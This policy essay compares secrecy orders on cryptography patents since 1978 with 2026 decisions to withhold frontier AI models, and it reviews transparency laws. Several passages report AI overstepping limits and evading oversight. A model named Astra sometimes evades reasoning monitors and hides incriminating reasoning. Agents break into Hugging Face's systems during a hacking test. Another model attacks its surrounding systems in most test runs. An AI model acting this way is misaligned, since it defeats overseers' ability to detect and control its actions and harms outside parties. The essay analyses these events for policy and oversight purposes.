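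Another safeguard is a monitoring system that checks the model's reasoning and actions and stops any that look unauthorised. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that this monitoring had become harder. Astra was less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and when testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. The company also said that Astra was less likely to break security restrictions in the first place. That gives some reason for confidence, but it means OpenAI was relying more on the model to behave well as its ability to detect misbehaviour weakened.

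On 1 December, AISI published further evidence about the rating in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which describes attacks on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that had been through a security design review and contained no deliberately planted way in. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor that OpenAI released in November, succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

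AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results may overstate what a customer could get the models to do. The institute's blog post, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, adds that the network had no active defenders and that a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. AISI still concluded that the results supported the Critical rating for both models, which were already on sale.

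Anthropic withheld a model for a danger that its policy did not list, while OpenAI released two models that met its own definition of the most serious cyber risk. The Critical rating did bring Astra delays, stricter controls during development and limits on some uses. But no one could have predicted from a model's rating alone whether the public would get it.

### Models that stay inside the company

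A company can still run a model it hasn't released, and that model can do damage outside the company. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while taking a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the breach involved an unreleased model other than Astra, and that other leading developers faced scrutiny after models escaped safeguards during testing.

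In response, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It isolated more of its research computers from the internet. It also extended its monitoring, previously concentrated on the work it considered riskiest, to all training and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who are expected to halt the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered.

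OpenAI placed further restrictions on Astra because of its possible Critical rating. Employees could use the model only after it passed an alignment test, which checks that a model behaves as intended, and at first only some employees had access. OpenAI also encrypted the stored versions of the model and stopped any work that did not yet meet the new rules. These measures do limit internal use, but OpenAI introduced many of them only after an accident had exposed the gaps.

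OpenAI later built a test modelled on the Hugging Face breach, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its safeguards off, tried this in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. Six days after the release, the company updated the system card to caution that seeing no failures does not prove a model is reliable in other settings.

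Anthropic's policy lets the company use a riskier model internally before telling the public. The company must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or runaway automated research than any model it has publicly analysed. This rule does not apply to an internal model whose unusual danger lies only in cyberattacks, as was largely the case with Mythos Preview.

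On 24 November 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, Axios reported that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their employers can safely release their strongest internal models. According to the report, both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones and have found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

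The account of the staff's views relies on unnamed employees, and "many" could mean a small minority of a large workforce. The companies replied on the record. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, but that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The Hugging Face breach supports Anthropic's point, since the model involved had never been on sale. A rule that keeps models internal would protect the public from malicious customers, but it would do much less to prevent harm from a model that acts on its own or misuse by the company's staff.

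### What the government does

The US government tests AI models under a voluntary programme, as at least one senior official has said publicly. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in August that the NSA was taking a key role in the programme, though the agency's deputy director did not say which companies were participating. The companies also work on testing with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Because the programme is voluntary, it gives neither agency formal power to refuse a release, though a company that depends on the government's goodwill may find its advice hard to ignore.

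The White House has also limited the government's own use of a restricted model. In June 2026, parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5, the less restricted of the two models that followed Mythos Preview, after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). The developer's approval was therefore not always enough to get access to a withheld model, even for the NSA, which now helps test such models.

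In an Axios article of 6 December, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) made the more far-reaching claim that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them. According to the article, the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models". VandeHei compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime and did not know why officials keep it quiet.

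VandeHei does not name a source for this claim or give a model, date or legal basis. The wording also does not make clear whether officials forbade a release, advised against one or asked for changes, and "pulled back" could refer to models that customers already had. The deputy director's statement in August makes it plausible that the NSA studies unreleased models closely, but it does not confirm that the government has stopped any from being released.

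Other parts of the article have more support. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics relevant to breaking encryption, and that the administration asked them to pause the work. Anthropic and OpenAI have since confirmed in a joint statement that they found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies evidently gave the government sensitive information months before the public knew about it.

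VandeHei considers the government's involvement "smart, proactive thinking" and argues that the NSA is the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the best models for dangerous abilities. That expertise is a good reason to involve the NSA, but the agency also breaks codes and gathers intelligence, so it may have its own uses for a capability it advises a company to withhold. An agency that sponsors a patent secrecy order can have the same conflict of interest, but the law requires a formal order, and the patent office publishes how many orders each agency obtained. No such count exists for the models VandeHei describes.

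Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a public set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. Reuters reported in December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads Trump's AI task force and also oversees the NSA. VandeHei thinks the NSA's hidden role in AI safety almost certainly influenced the choice of Clayton.

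An outside auditor could check whether a company followed its own release procedure, which would be useful when the same executives write and apply the rules. Hiring an auditor does not by itself give the auditor the power to block a release. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, so the first auditors may start work before they know what standard to apply.

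## Cryptography, from the secrecy orders of 1978 to the AI findings of 2026

The NSA deciphers the communications of foreign governments and protects the secret communications of the United States. Until the 1970s, the government had cryptography, the making and breaking of codes, largely to itself. University researchers and small companies then began to design strong encryption, and the agency looked for ways to restrain them. It sought restraints again in 2026, when AI models began to find weaknesses in codes.

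### Two inventions under order

George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, invented a cipher device to protect computers from intruders. The university applied for a patent through an affiliated foundation in October 1977, and six months later the patent office imposed a secrecy order at the NSA's request. Wallerstein (1982) recounts in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* that the office threatened Davida with a fine and prison for disclosing the invention's principles to anyone but federal agents. The office did not give a reason, say how long the order would last or mention any way to appeal.

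In the same month as the university, a small group of Seattle engineers led by Carl Nicolai applied for a patent on an inexpensive voice scrambler that they planned to sell. It used spread spectrum, a technique that scatters a radio signal over a wide band of frequencies. An internal NSA history describes the agency's review of this application in April 1978, and a reader quoted it in the comments on Schneier's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021). The history dates from 1996, and its author's name was still classified in 2021, according to *Security quote of the week* (2021).

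The NSA's specialists disagreed about the scrambler. Neither the research directorate nor the one responsible for protecting American communications wanted a secrecy order. Howard Rosenblum, a senior official, argued that it was too late to suppress spread spectrum because so many unclassified systems already used it. The Operations directorate, which gathered foreign intelligence, considered the invention dangerous. Admiral Bobby Inman, the agency's director, sided with Operations and requested the order.

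Both orders drew protests and wide press coverage. The patent office lifted Davida's in June 1978 and Nicolai's in October. That left Nicolai's group little time to file for patents abroad. Inventors who file abroad within a year of their first application can claim its date, and the group's year ended on 20 October.

Inman then explained the two decisions to the journal *Science*, in the first press interview by any NSA director. The House Committee on Government Operations later reprinted much of the interview. Inman called the Davida order a "bureaucratic error". Mid-level managers had requested it, although the material had already appeared in print, and the agency had no internal procedure for challenging them. After the publicity, Inman had a higher-level committee review such requests, and it found that the order was unwarranted.

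Inman defended the Nicolai order, which he had authorised himself under the new procedure. When reviewers disagreed, he said, the NSA should "err on the side of national security". Under the procedure, the people best placed to object had raised a good objection, but they could not prevent the order. By 1980 Inman had tightened the rule so that a board of the agency's most senior employees had to agree before it could request any secrecy order. The agency had also cut its orders to seven, six of them on inventions from the 1930s.

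The House committee welcomed the change but did not accept Inman's excuse for the Davida order. The statute makes the head of an agency responsible, so the committee thought the NSA could not blame a well-meaning mistake by middle managers. The committee also doubted that the NSA should have seen such an application at all, because the National Science Foundation (NSF) had supported Davida's work. It read the law to mean that when one agency has a property interest in an invention, only that agency may ask for a secrecy order.

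Inman rejected the complaint that the agency had interfered with academic freedom. He said Davida could have published the work in a journal without risking a secrecy order, whereas a patent application showed that the inventor wanted to share it only for profit. Not all applicants are seeking profit, however. The committee cited the tyre maker Goodyear, which had applied for patents on a way to dispose of toxic chemicals and promised to give the patents to the public. Inman's argument also implies that the order could protect little, because the NSA could stop only the patent, and the same idea would be just as useful to a foreign government if it appeared in a journal.

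### Inman's case for more control

In a speech in January 1979, Inman described two ways civilian research could damage the NSA's work. It could show foreign governments that their codes were weak, or help them adopt better ones, so that the agency could no longer read their messages. Researchers could also publish methods similar to those the US government used, and so help others attack American codes.

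A cryptography paper could do harm decades after its publication because cipher equipment stayed in use for so long. According to Wallerstein, some American machines in use in 1982 dated from shortly after the Second World War, and the NSA was designing systems to last until 2030. But American companies also increasingly depended on electronic communications, and needed good encryption to protect them from fraud and sabotage. Wallerstein warned that too much secrecy about cryptography could itself damage national security.

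Inman thought the government had too few legal powers. A secrecy order could apply only if someone sought a patent, and the export rules mainly covered equipment and technical information directly related to that equipment. In May 1978 the Justice Department had advised the White House that the export rules were unconstitutional where they restrained the disclosure of privately developed cryptographic ideas, though Inman disagreed.

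He nevertheless proposed strict conditions for any new restriction on publishing in the United States. It should apply only to a core of critical information, and its terms should be as clear as secrecy allowed. The government should bear the burden of proof and obtain approval from a court, perhaps one created for the purpose. Anyone who lost money because of the restriction should receive full and prompt compensation.

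Many years later, Inman told Stanford University's alumni magazine that in hindsight he would have been interested in how quickly the researchers could make their systems available, rather than in guarding against damage to the agency's intelligence gathering (quoted in Sean, 2015, *An Early History of the Crypto Wars*).

### Conditions on research grants

The NSA also tried to influence research through National Science Foundation funding. In April 1977 two NSA officials told the foundation that a presidential directive seemed to give the NSA control over all cryptographic work. The foundation's lawyers had already looked and found no such rule for research. The foundation agreed to let the NSA comment on proposals, but would not accept a recommendation to reject one unless the NSA gave reasons.

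In 1980 the NSA objected to two proposals, by Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, saying that publishing the results could seriously harm national security. It offered to fund the work itself. Adleman did not want the agency's money, and wondered what would happen if it tried to classify the results and he refused.

The NSF eventually funded both researchers. Adleman had to report any results that might need classification and delay publishing them for up to 60 days while officials reviewed them. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where Rivest worked, objected to these terms and negotiated different ones. MIT already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment.

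### Voluntary review of research papers

The Davida order and Inman's call for a dialogue led the American Council on Education, an association of universities and colleges, to set up the Public Cryptography Study Group, which first met in March 1980. Its nine members included university administrators, NSA general counsel Daniel Schwartz, and mathematicians and computer scientists nominated by professional societies. Davida was a member, and the chairman was Werner Baum, who had headed the university in Milwaukee at the time of the order.

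Schwartz asked the group to assume that civilian cryptography could sometimes endanger national security. The members had to accept this without seeing the evidence, which was secret, because they neither had nor sought security clearances. In May 1980 they voted 7 to 1 to consider a system of prior restraint, without yet deciding whether they wanted one. Cipher Deavours, a mathematician who attended as an observer, complained that few members knew anything about cryptology and that some had consulted for the NSA.

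The group rejected compulsory review, partly because it could not judge how much secrecy was necessary. It also expected researchers to cooperate more readily with a voluntary system, and recommended a trial of one. The NSA would consult the professional societies, decide which subjects to cover, and invite authors to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to a journal. The agency would reply promptly and explain, as far as it could, any cuts, changes or delays it wanted.

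An author who disagreed could ask for a second opinion from a committee of five, two appointed by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. The science adviser's appointees would have had a majority, and the secrecy-order system had no equivalent arrangement. Neither authors nor publishers had to take part or follow the advice.

Davida, the only member to dissent, argued in a minority report that basic research in cryptography was hard to separate from knowledge directly usable in real systems. He had told Congress that microprocessors could turn a theoretical procedure into a working cipher machine almost overnight. He also feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one, and that the NSA would cite the group's report as evidence that controls were necessary.

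By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and found a security problem in only two. Wallerstein reports that it resolved both cases to everyone's satisfaction. The reviews seem to have done little to obstruct research, though these numbers don't show whether the reviews prevented any harm. The numbers also leave out papers that authors chose not to submit, or perhaps not to write.

The NSA still worried that a "blockbuster" paper, one reporting a radical breakthrough, could slip through a system that authors were free to ignore. It also saw a danger in journals reviewing a paper at the same time as the agency, since other people would already have copies.

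Voluntary review later fell out of use, and cryptographers now generally publish without sending their work to the NSA first. The system had relied on the field being small. In 1982 its few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, published fewer than 100 papers a year. As the field grew and spread to more countries, the NSA would have needed the cooperation of many authors who had little to gain from a review.

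### The AI findings and the pause

Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic separately found the weaknesses in internet encryption in 2026 while testing unreleased models. The companies have not published the exact dates or their methods. According to their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. Correcting a programming mistake would therefore not remove them. The companies consulted the US government on what to disclose and when.

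Anthropic, Google and OpenAI paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. The details come from a Reuters report, published by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), which relies on two unnamed people familiar with the matter. One of them said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October. Google's work stopped in November. OpenAI's pause became public around the end of that month, but the report doesn't give its start date.

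On 2 December the NSA told operators of national security systems to switch immediately to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. These methods rest on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. Eight technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, backed the call the same day, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*.

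The NSA had also briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Its chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use, but said it posed no immediate threat. Investors were still alarmed, and Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, lost more than 20% of its value, as Wheatley (2026) reported in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*.

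On 3 December *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had caused the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies' joint statement, published two days later, did not mention a pause. In it, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They also said they were adding safeguards to stop both their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They planned to move their own systems to post-quantum methods in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

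On 6 December Reuters reported that the NSA was considering much broader restrictions and had shared its proposals with AI companies. People in the industry would need government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work. The NSA would get a first look at any significant code-breaking result achieved with AI, and companies would have to limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements, how widely they would apply or which agency would enforce them.

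### What a pause can achieve

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a 6 December podcast that the government was right to take charge of code-breaking research. He called encryption "a little bit of special case" because the government has a strong interest in it, and said officials should decide "who sees what when". A company can't easily judge how a weakness in encryption would affect military communications or intelligence work, which supports Altman's view. But his remarks concern who should control sensitive work, so someone could agree with him and still want the research to continue.

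Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, expects the NSA's effort to fail because foreign AI companies will be free to do the research that American ones cannot. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he told Reuters. His argument is supported by the fact that two companies found weaknesses separately at about the same time, although they have not said whether they found the same ones. A third developer with a similar model might well find some too.

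However, the NSA may want only enough time for important users to change their encryption, rather than a lasting monopoly. OpenAI and Anthropic, which have plenty of money and engineers, could still need almost seven months after the warning. Organisations with older equipment will probably take longer. One of Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. If that is roughly right, and Chinese developers look for the same weaknesses, secrecy would end before even the best-prepared companies had finished.

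The same source said that Anthropic had already lost nearly two months to the pause. Comparing this with the estimated Chinese lag, of which it is about two-thirds, can mislead because the pause applied to cryptography and Anthropic could continue to improve its models in other ways. More directly, its researchers spent two months not looking for weaknesses that others may be looking for. Both sources said that this frustrated some AI researchers and cryptographers.

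Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, argued that week for careful disclosure but against slowing research. OpenAI and Anthropic cited her view that slower research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. They added that finding a weakness early gives defenders time to act. *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports that industry leaders and independent experts also believe research controls would hurt national security.

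Goldwasser's position separates keeping a finding secret from stopping the research, which the NSA's request combined. A company can keep a finding secret until users have protected themselves, as software firms often do with security flaws, and continue to look for others. Stopping the research leaves the government and the companies unaware of weaknesses that they might otherwise have corrected.

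The best argument for stopping is that a foreign government could steal a finding and use it at once. China is an obvious concern because its developers are thought to be close behind. A short pause could be sensible because it would leave spies no new discoveries to steal while the companies improve their security. The argument becomes less persuasive once that security is in place, and it doesn't apply to a weakness that Chinese researchers could find themselves.

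### An agency that breaks and protects codes

A newly discovered weakness in an encryption method is useful to the NSA's intelligence gatherers for as long as foreign targets keep using that method. The people who protect American systems want everyone in the United States to stop using it as soon as possible, but it is difficult to get them to stop without warning the targets. According to Wheatley, Soghoian complains that nobody can tell whether "the sword or the shield" is in charge at the agency.

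The Nicolai case is unusual because the NSA's later history shows how the agency decided it. The directorate that protected communications saw no reason for secrecy, but the one that intercepted them did, and the director sided with the second. Nobody outside the NSA took part in the decision, and outsiders learned of the disagreement only when the history became public decades later.

The NSA's work on the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher that the government adopted in the 1970s for civilian use, had aroused similar suspicion. A Senate committee found in 1978 that the agency had persuaded IBM, which developed the cipher, to accept a shorter key, which gives an attacker fewer possibilities to try. Bernstein (2022), in *NSA's influence on cryptographic standards*, quotes a passage on whether a public standard could be made to resist everything except "a massive brute force attack", in which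 the attacker tries the keys one after another. The committee also concluded that the NSA had not tampered with the design. Inman later pointed out that the agency had approved the cipher for some classified information, which would have been strange if it had thought the cipher unsafe.

In December 2026 the agency seems to have given more weight to protection than to intelligence. Its warning that operators should change their encryption immediately also alerted foreign governments, some of which will presumably follow the advice. It could have kept quiet if it had cared only about intelligence. But it had known of the weaknesses for some time before the warning, and it has not explained how it used that time or who decided when to go public.

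The proposed first look would make such choices more frequent. The NSA would learn of each important finding before the users of the affected system did, and could exploit the weakness while deciding whether to warn them. Even after a warning, it could use the finding to read messages it had already intercepted and stored. But the agency has some of the government's best cryptographers, and a body without that expertise could struggle to tell a serious finding from a harmless one.

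Alternatively, the NSA could advise while another body decides. Reuters notes that the Commerce Department has historically been responsible for controlling the spread of American cryptography. In the study group's system, too, most members of the review committee came from outside the NSA.

### A statute in 1978 and a request in 2026

The 1978 secrecy orders were harsh but formal legal acts, while the 2026 pause was, as far as is known, only a request. The table compares both with the voluntary review system.

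| | Secrecy orders, 1978 | Voluntary review, early 1980s | Research pause, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Invention Secrecy Act | None; authors chose to take part | None made public |
| Notice | Letter to the applicant with the penalties but no reasons | Comments to the author, with reasons where possible | Private request, revealed by the press |
| Time limit | End of a national emergency declared in 1950, plus six months | Prompt reply expected; no power to delay a paper | None known |
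| Appeal | To the secretary of commerce | To a committee of five | None known |

The legal protections in 1978 were weaker than they looked. The Act's one-year term did not apply, because President Truman's Korean War emergency declaration kept every order in force without review until March 1979. An applicant could appeal to the secretary of commerce, but patent office rules required a petition to the sponsoring agency first. Davida's letter mentioned neither the appeal nor the petition requirement. Both orders ended early, after protests and press coverage.

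The protests were possible because each order was a document addressed to a particular person. Davida knew what the government had forbidden and under which law, and had a university to help him object. In 2026 the NSA made its request to companies, whose researchers could complain about it only internally or anonymously to reporters.

An informal request let the NSA act within weeks and adjust the terms as it learned more, and it let the companies agree without admitting that the government had power over their research. The 1951 Act would also have been difficult to use, since no one has reported a patent application for the findings. The danger was also greater this time. The material in Davida's application was already in print and Nicolai's scrambler used well-known techniques, whereas British officials have confirmed that the AI discovery is new. The mistakes of 1978 therefore don't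 show that the NSA was wrong to intervene in 2026.

Even so, the pause met hardly any of the conditions that Inman proposed in 1979. No published rule defines which research it covers, no court is known to have approved it, and no compensation has been announced. The companies' consent may make court approval unnecessary for a few weeks, but it is a poor basis for an indefinite halt, particularly if the NSA turns its proposals into requirements.

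A clearance requirement would go further than the old orders because it could cut researchers off from their own work. Davida could not tell others about his device, but he still knew how it worked. One of Reuters' sources said some non-American cryptographers could have their work classified and lose access to it. AI companies employ many foreign experts and would have to seek exemptions for them or reserve the research for American staff.

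## What is written down and who can read it

Every secrecy order produces several documents, including a letter like the one that told George Davida of his order in 1978. Outsiders can read almost none of these documents until the order ends. AI developers have published long reports on some of the models they withhold and little or nothing on others.

### The file behind an order

The file contains the patent application and the dated signatures of the agency officials who inspected it. The commissioner of patents sends the owner a letter setting out the restrictions. The type of order determines how much explanation the owner gets.

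A type 1 order cites the export rule that covers the invention. According to *The Secrecy Order Program in the United States Patent & Trademark Office*, military reviewers in 1991 had to look up the exact entry and include it in their recommendation, so an owner who thought the rule did not apply had a specific entry to dispute. A type 2 order gave the classification level but not the authority for the classification or instructions for ending it. The same description mentions no comparable information in a type 3 order, the general kind that an independent inventor with a classifiable idea would receive.

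USPTO advises applicants to ask the sponsoring agency which parts of the application are sensitive, and the order now names that agency. USPTO also cautions that an order is not a sign that the invention is valuable or that the government plans to use it.

The patent office tells the applicant whenever the sponsoring agency renews the order, but the regulations do not require the agency to explain what it reconsidered. If the invention otherwise qualifies for a patent, the USPTO explains that it also issues a notice called Form D-10, which closes the examination. The last document is the letter that lifts the order.

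Until then the office keeps the file in a locked vault that only screened, cleared and trained staff can enter. Anyone else needs written authorisation to inspect it. The USPTO does not accept petitions about secrecy orders electronically, because they are highly sensitive and too few arrive to justify the cost of a secure system.

### What the yearly totals show

While a secrecy order is in force, the public knows of it only as part of a total. The patent office has released annual figures under the Freedom of Information Act, and the Federation of American Scientists publishes them. They show how many orders are in force, how many are new and how many were rescinded, along with the agencies and types of order involved, but not the technologies. When the office reported 108 new orders for fiscal 2006, the Federation remarked that the character of the inventions "could not be ascertained"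 and that this was intended.

Outsiders can still check whether the yearly counts are consistent. At the end of fiscal 2023, 6,155 orders were in force. Adding the 356 new orders of 2024 and subtracting the 40 rescissions gives 6,471, the total that the Federation of American Scientists lists for the end of that year. The figures for the three previous years also add up, so the office does not seem to be losing track of orders or letting them lapse unreported.

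The totals also revealed the jump in new orders in 2024 and the puzzling absence of John Doe orders that year. They can't show whether any order was justified, because an agency that suppressed harmless inventions could report the same numbers as one that chose well. Knowing the criteria would help a little, but the public has only the 1971 edition of the screening list and a redacted edition from 2009. Both appear in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy*, an index of released records.

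This form of oversight depends on someone asking for the figures and publishing them. Steven Aftergood compiled the federation's table alone, and it stops at September 2024.

### What researchers recovered from lifted orders

Once an order ends, outsiders can begin to identify the invention. The researcher Michael Ravnitzky obtained a list of orders rescinded in 2005 and 2006 through a freedom-of-information request. The Federation of American Scientists pointed out that readers could look up each application number on the patent office's website. The first application was for a rocket engine chamber with channels inside its walls.

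In *Do Patents Enable Disclosure?*, the economists de Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri (2023) did this on a much larger scale. They used a public dataset of the patent office's dealings with applicants to find 2,542 patents, filed between 1982 and 2000, that had once been under a secrecy order. They worked out how long each order had lasted from the letters that imposed, renewed and lifted it. Excluding those on foreign-owned patents, the orders lasted 4.1 years on average and 23 years at most, though the most common length was one year.

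They could also see what the inventions were, which yearly totals don't show. In a subset of 725 patents, the largest class was a miscellaneous one for materials, with 52 patents, followed by radar and similar radio systems with 50 and ammunition and explosives with 33.

The sample includes only inventions whose orders had ended and that later received patents. Inventions that are still secret are missing, so the average of 4.1 years probably understates how long orders last. The dataset also doesn't record rescissions before 1981. Its biggest limitation for judging the system is that it covers correspondence between the office and applicants, where an agency's internal arguments would not normally appear. The economists could study what happened to later inventions, but not whether the agencies had been right about the danger.

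### What developers publish about withheld models

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview gave the public far more information than a secrecy order does. Anyone could read that the model existed, how it had performed in tests and why the company was withholding it. The card did not make clear who had decided to withhold it, so outsiders have to infer that from the company's policy.

Anthropic chose to publish this much. The public knows mainly from the press about the stronger models that Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly keep in-house. Anthropic's reporting rule for internal models does not cover a model that is dangerous only as a hacking tool, so Anthropic could have such a model without mentioning it.

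### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model. The law applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. *California SB 53* (2025), the text in AGORA's collection of AI laws, defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it.

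Under this definition, a limited release still counts. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to partners for their own security work, so it probably had to publish a report even though the general public could not use the model. A company does not have to publish a report for a model that only employees and outside testers use.

The report must include the release date, the intended uses and any general restrictions. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as the report (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). But the developer doesn't have to explain why it limited access or name the people who decided.

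A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The summaries are exempt from public-records requests, and the office must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know. Officials might learn from the summaries that a company has an unusually dangerous model but not which one, because the summaries don't have to list models.

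The definition of catastrophic risk narrows this further. It covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight". Attacks by a model that a criminal closely directed might therefore fall outside the definition, although misuse by human attackers was one of Anthropic's main reasons for withholding Mythos Preview.

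New York's RAISE Act is similar. The governor signed the original in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, says the amendments aligned the act with California's law and gave the state's financial regulator broad power to make and enforce rules.

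The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a developer to get the regulator's agreement before reporting on internal use less often than every three months. The regulator can share the summaries it receives with other government bodies. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement every two years, but it covers the company's owners, addresses and contacts, not its models.

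California will publish annual reports from 2027, and New York from 2028, with anonymised information about critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone. But outsiders will get no count of the models companies are withholding. New York's regulator could add one without a new law, because it may include anything in its report that it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models.

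### The European Union

The EU's AI Act relies more on confidential reporting. It requires developers to disclose information directly to regulators, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Under rules for general-purpose models that have applied since August 2025, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has reached, or will reach, 10<sup>25</sup> training operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Commission could therefore learn of a powerful model before its release.

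Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, agree to send the AI Office a report on each of their most capable models by the time they put it on the market. The report explains why the developer considers the risks of release acceptable, so a decision not to release a model produces no equivalent document. The AI Act also mainly covers models on the European market, and may not apply to a model that never leaves the company.

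### Redactions that nobody has to check

Both American laws let developers remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish. Developers must describe and justify each redaction as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. In *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, Hattingh (2025) criticised earlier drafts of these laws for providing no process for contesting a redaction. The final redaction clauses still don't include one.

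The problem is serious for withheld models because trade secrecy covers so much. Hattingh points out that even the fact that a company has achieved a particular capability could qualify as a trade secret if competitors would benefit from knowing it. A company could then cite its commercial interest to hide what a safety reviewer needs to know. Hattingh proposes that developers submit their redactions to the state's attorney general, who could challenge them, and that trade secrecy give way when the public needs the information to understand a catastrophic risk.

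### The fields of a usable record

The table lists the information a reviewer would need to judge whether something should stay secret, and shows how fully the existing documents provide it.

| Field | Secrecy order | Withheld AI model |
|---|---|---|
| What is withheld | Yes, in the patent application | Partly, if the developer publishes a system card |
| Evidence of danger | Very little beyond an export rule or classification level | Partly, in test results and confidential summaries |
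| Who decided | The agency, not necessarily the official | The company, not necessarily the executives |
| Dissent | No | No |
| Permitted uses | Yes, in the order and any permits | Partly, for outside users but not for staff |
| Expiry date | Yes, one year unless renewed | No |
| Conditions for release | No | Partly, in the general rules of safety frameworks |

Withheld findings are less well covered than models. The two state laws deal with models, risk assessments and incidents, so neither requires a company that discovers a weakness in encryption to file anything about it.

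Recording dissent would take little effort and would be very useful to a reviewer, because it shows which judgement is most likely to be wrong. The wartime patent office recorded it on a single form. The NSA's specialists disagreed about Carl Nicolai's scrambler, but the public learned this only decades later. At OpenAI, one line in the record could show whether the leadership followed the advice of its safety specialists.

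If a developer states its conditions for releasing a withheld capability, outsiders can more easily judge a later decision to release it. Anthropic released Fable 5 about two months after announcing that Mythos Preview was too dangerous for the public. If it had said in April how well its safeguards had to perform before a release, outsiders could have checked in June whether the safeguards met that standard.

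### When the record is itself a clue

A record of withheld information can help the people from whom the information is withheld. Patent rules forbid owners to mention a secrecy order to foreign nationals who already know of the invention, presumably because the order would show that the US government takes the invention seriously. News that an AI model has a certain ability can likewise persuade a competitor that the ability is worth pursuing.

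This is a good argument against publishing some records, but not against keeping them. A company can write a full account and show it only to a reviewer with the right clearance. Theft remains a risk, particularly if one office collects every developer's accounts. The office could reduce that risk by holding only the reasons, dates and names, while each developer keeps the technical evidence on its own premises for inspection.

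Even totals could identify a withheld AI model, because only a handful of companies train frontier models. A report that one model was withheld for its hacking skills might be enough. Patent totals carry less risk because no single invention stands out among 356 new secrecy orders. Publishing the AI figures a year late, or without company names, would make identification less likely.

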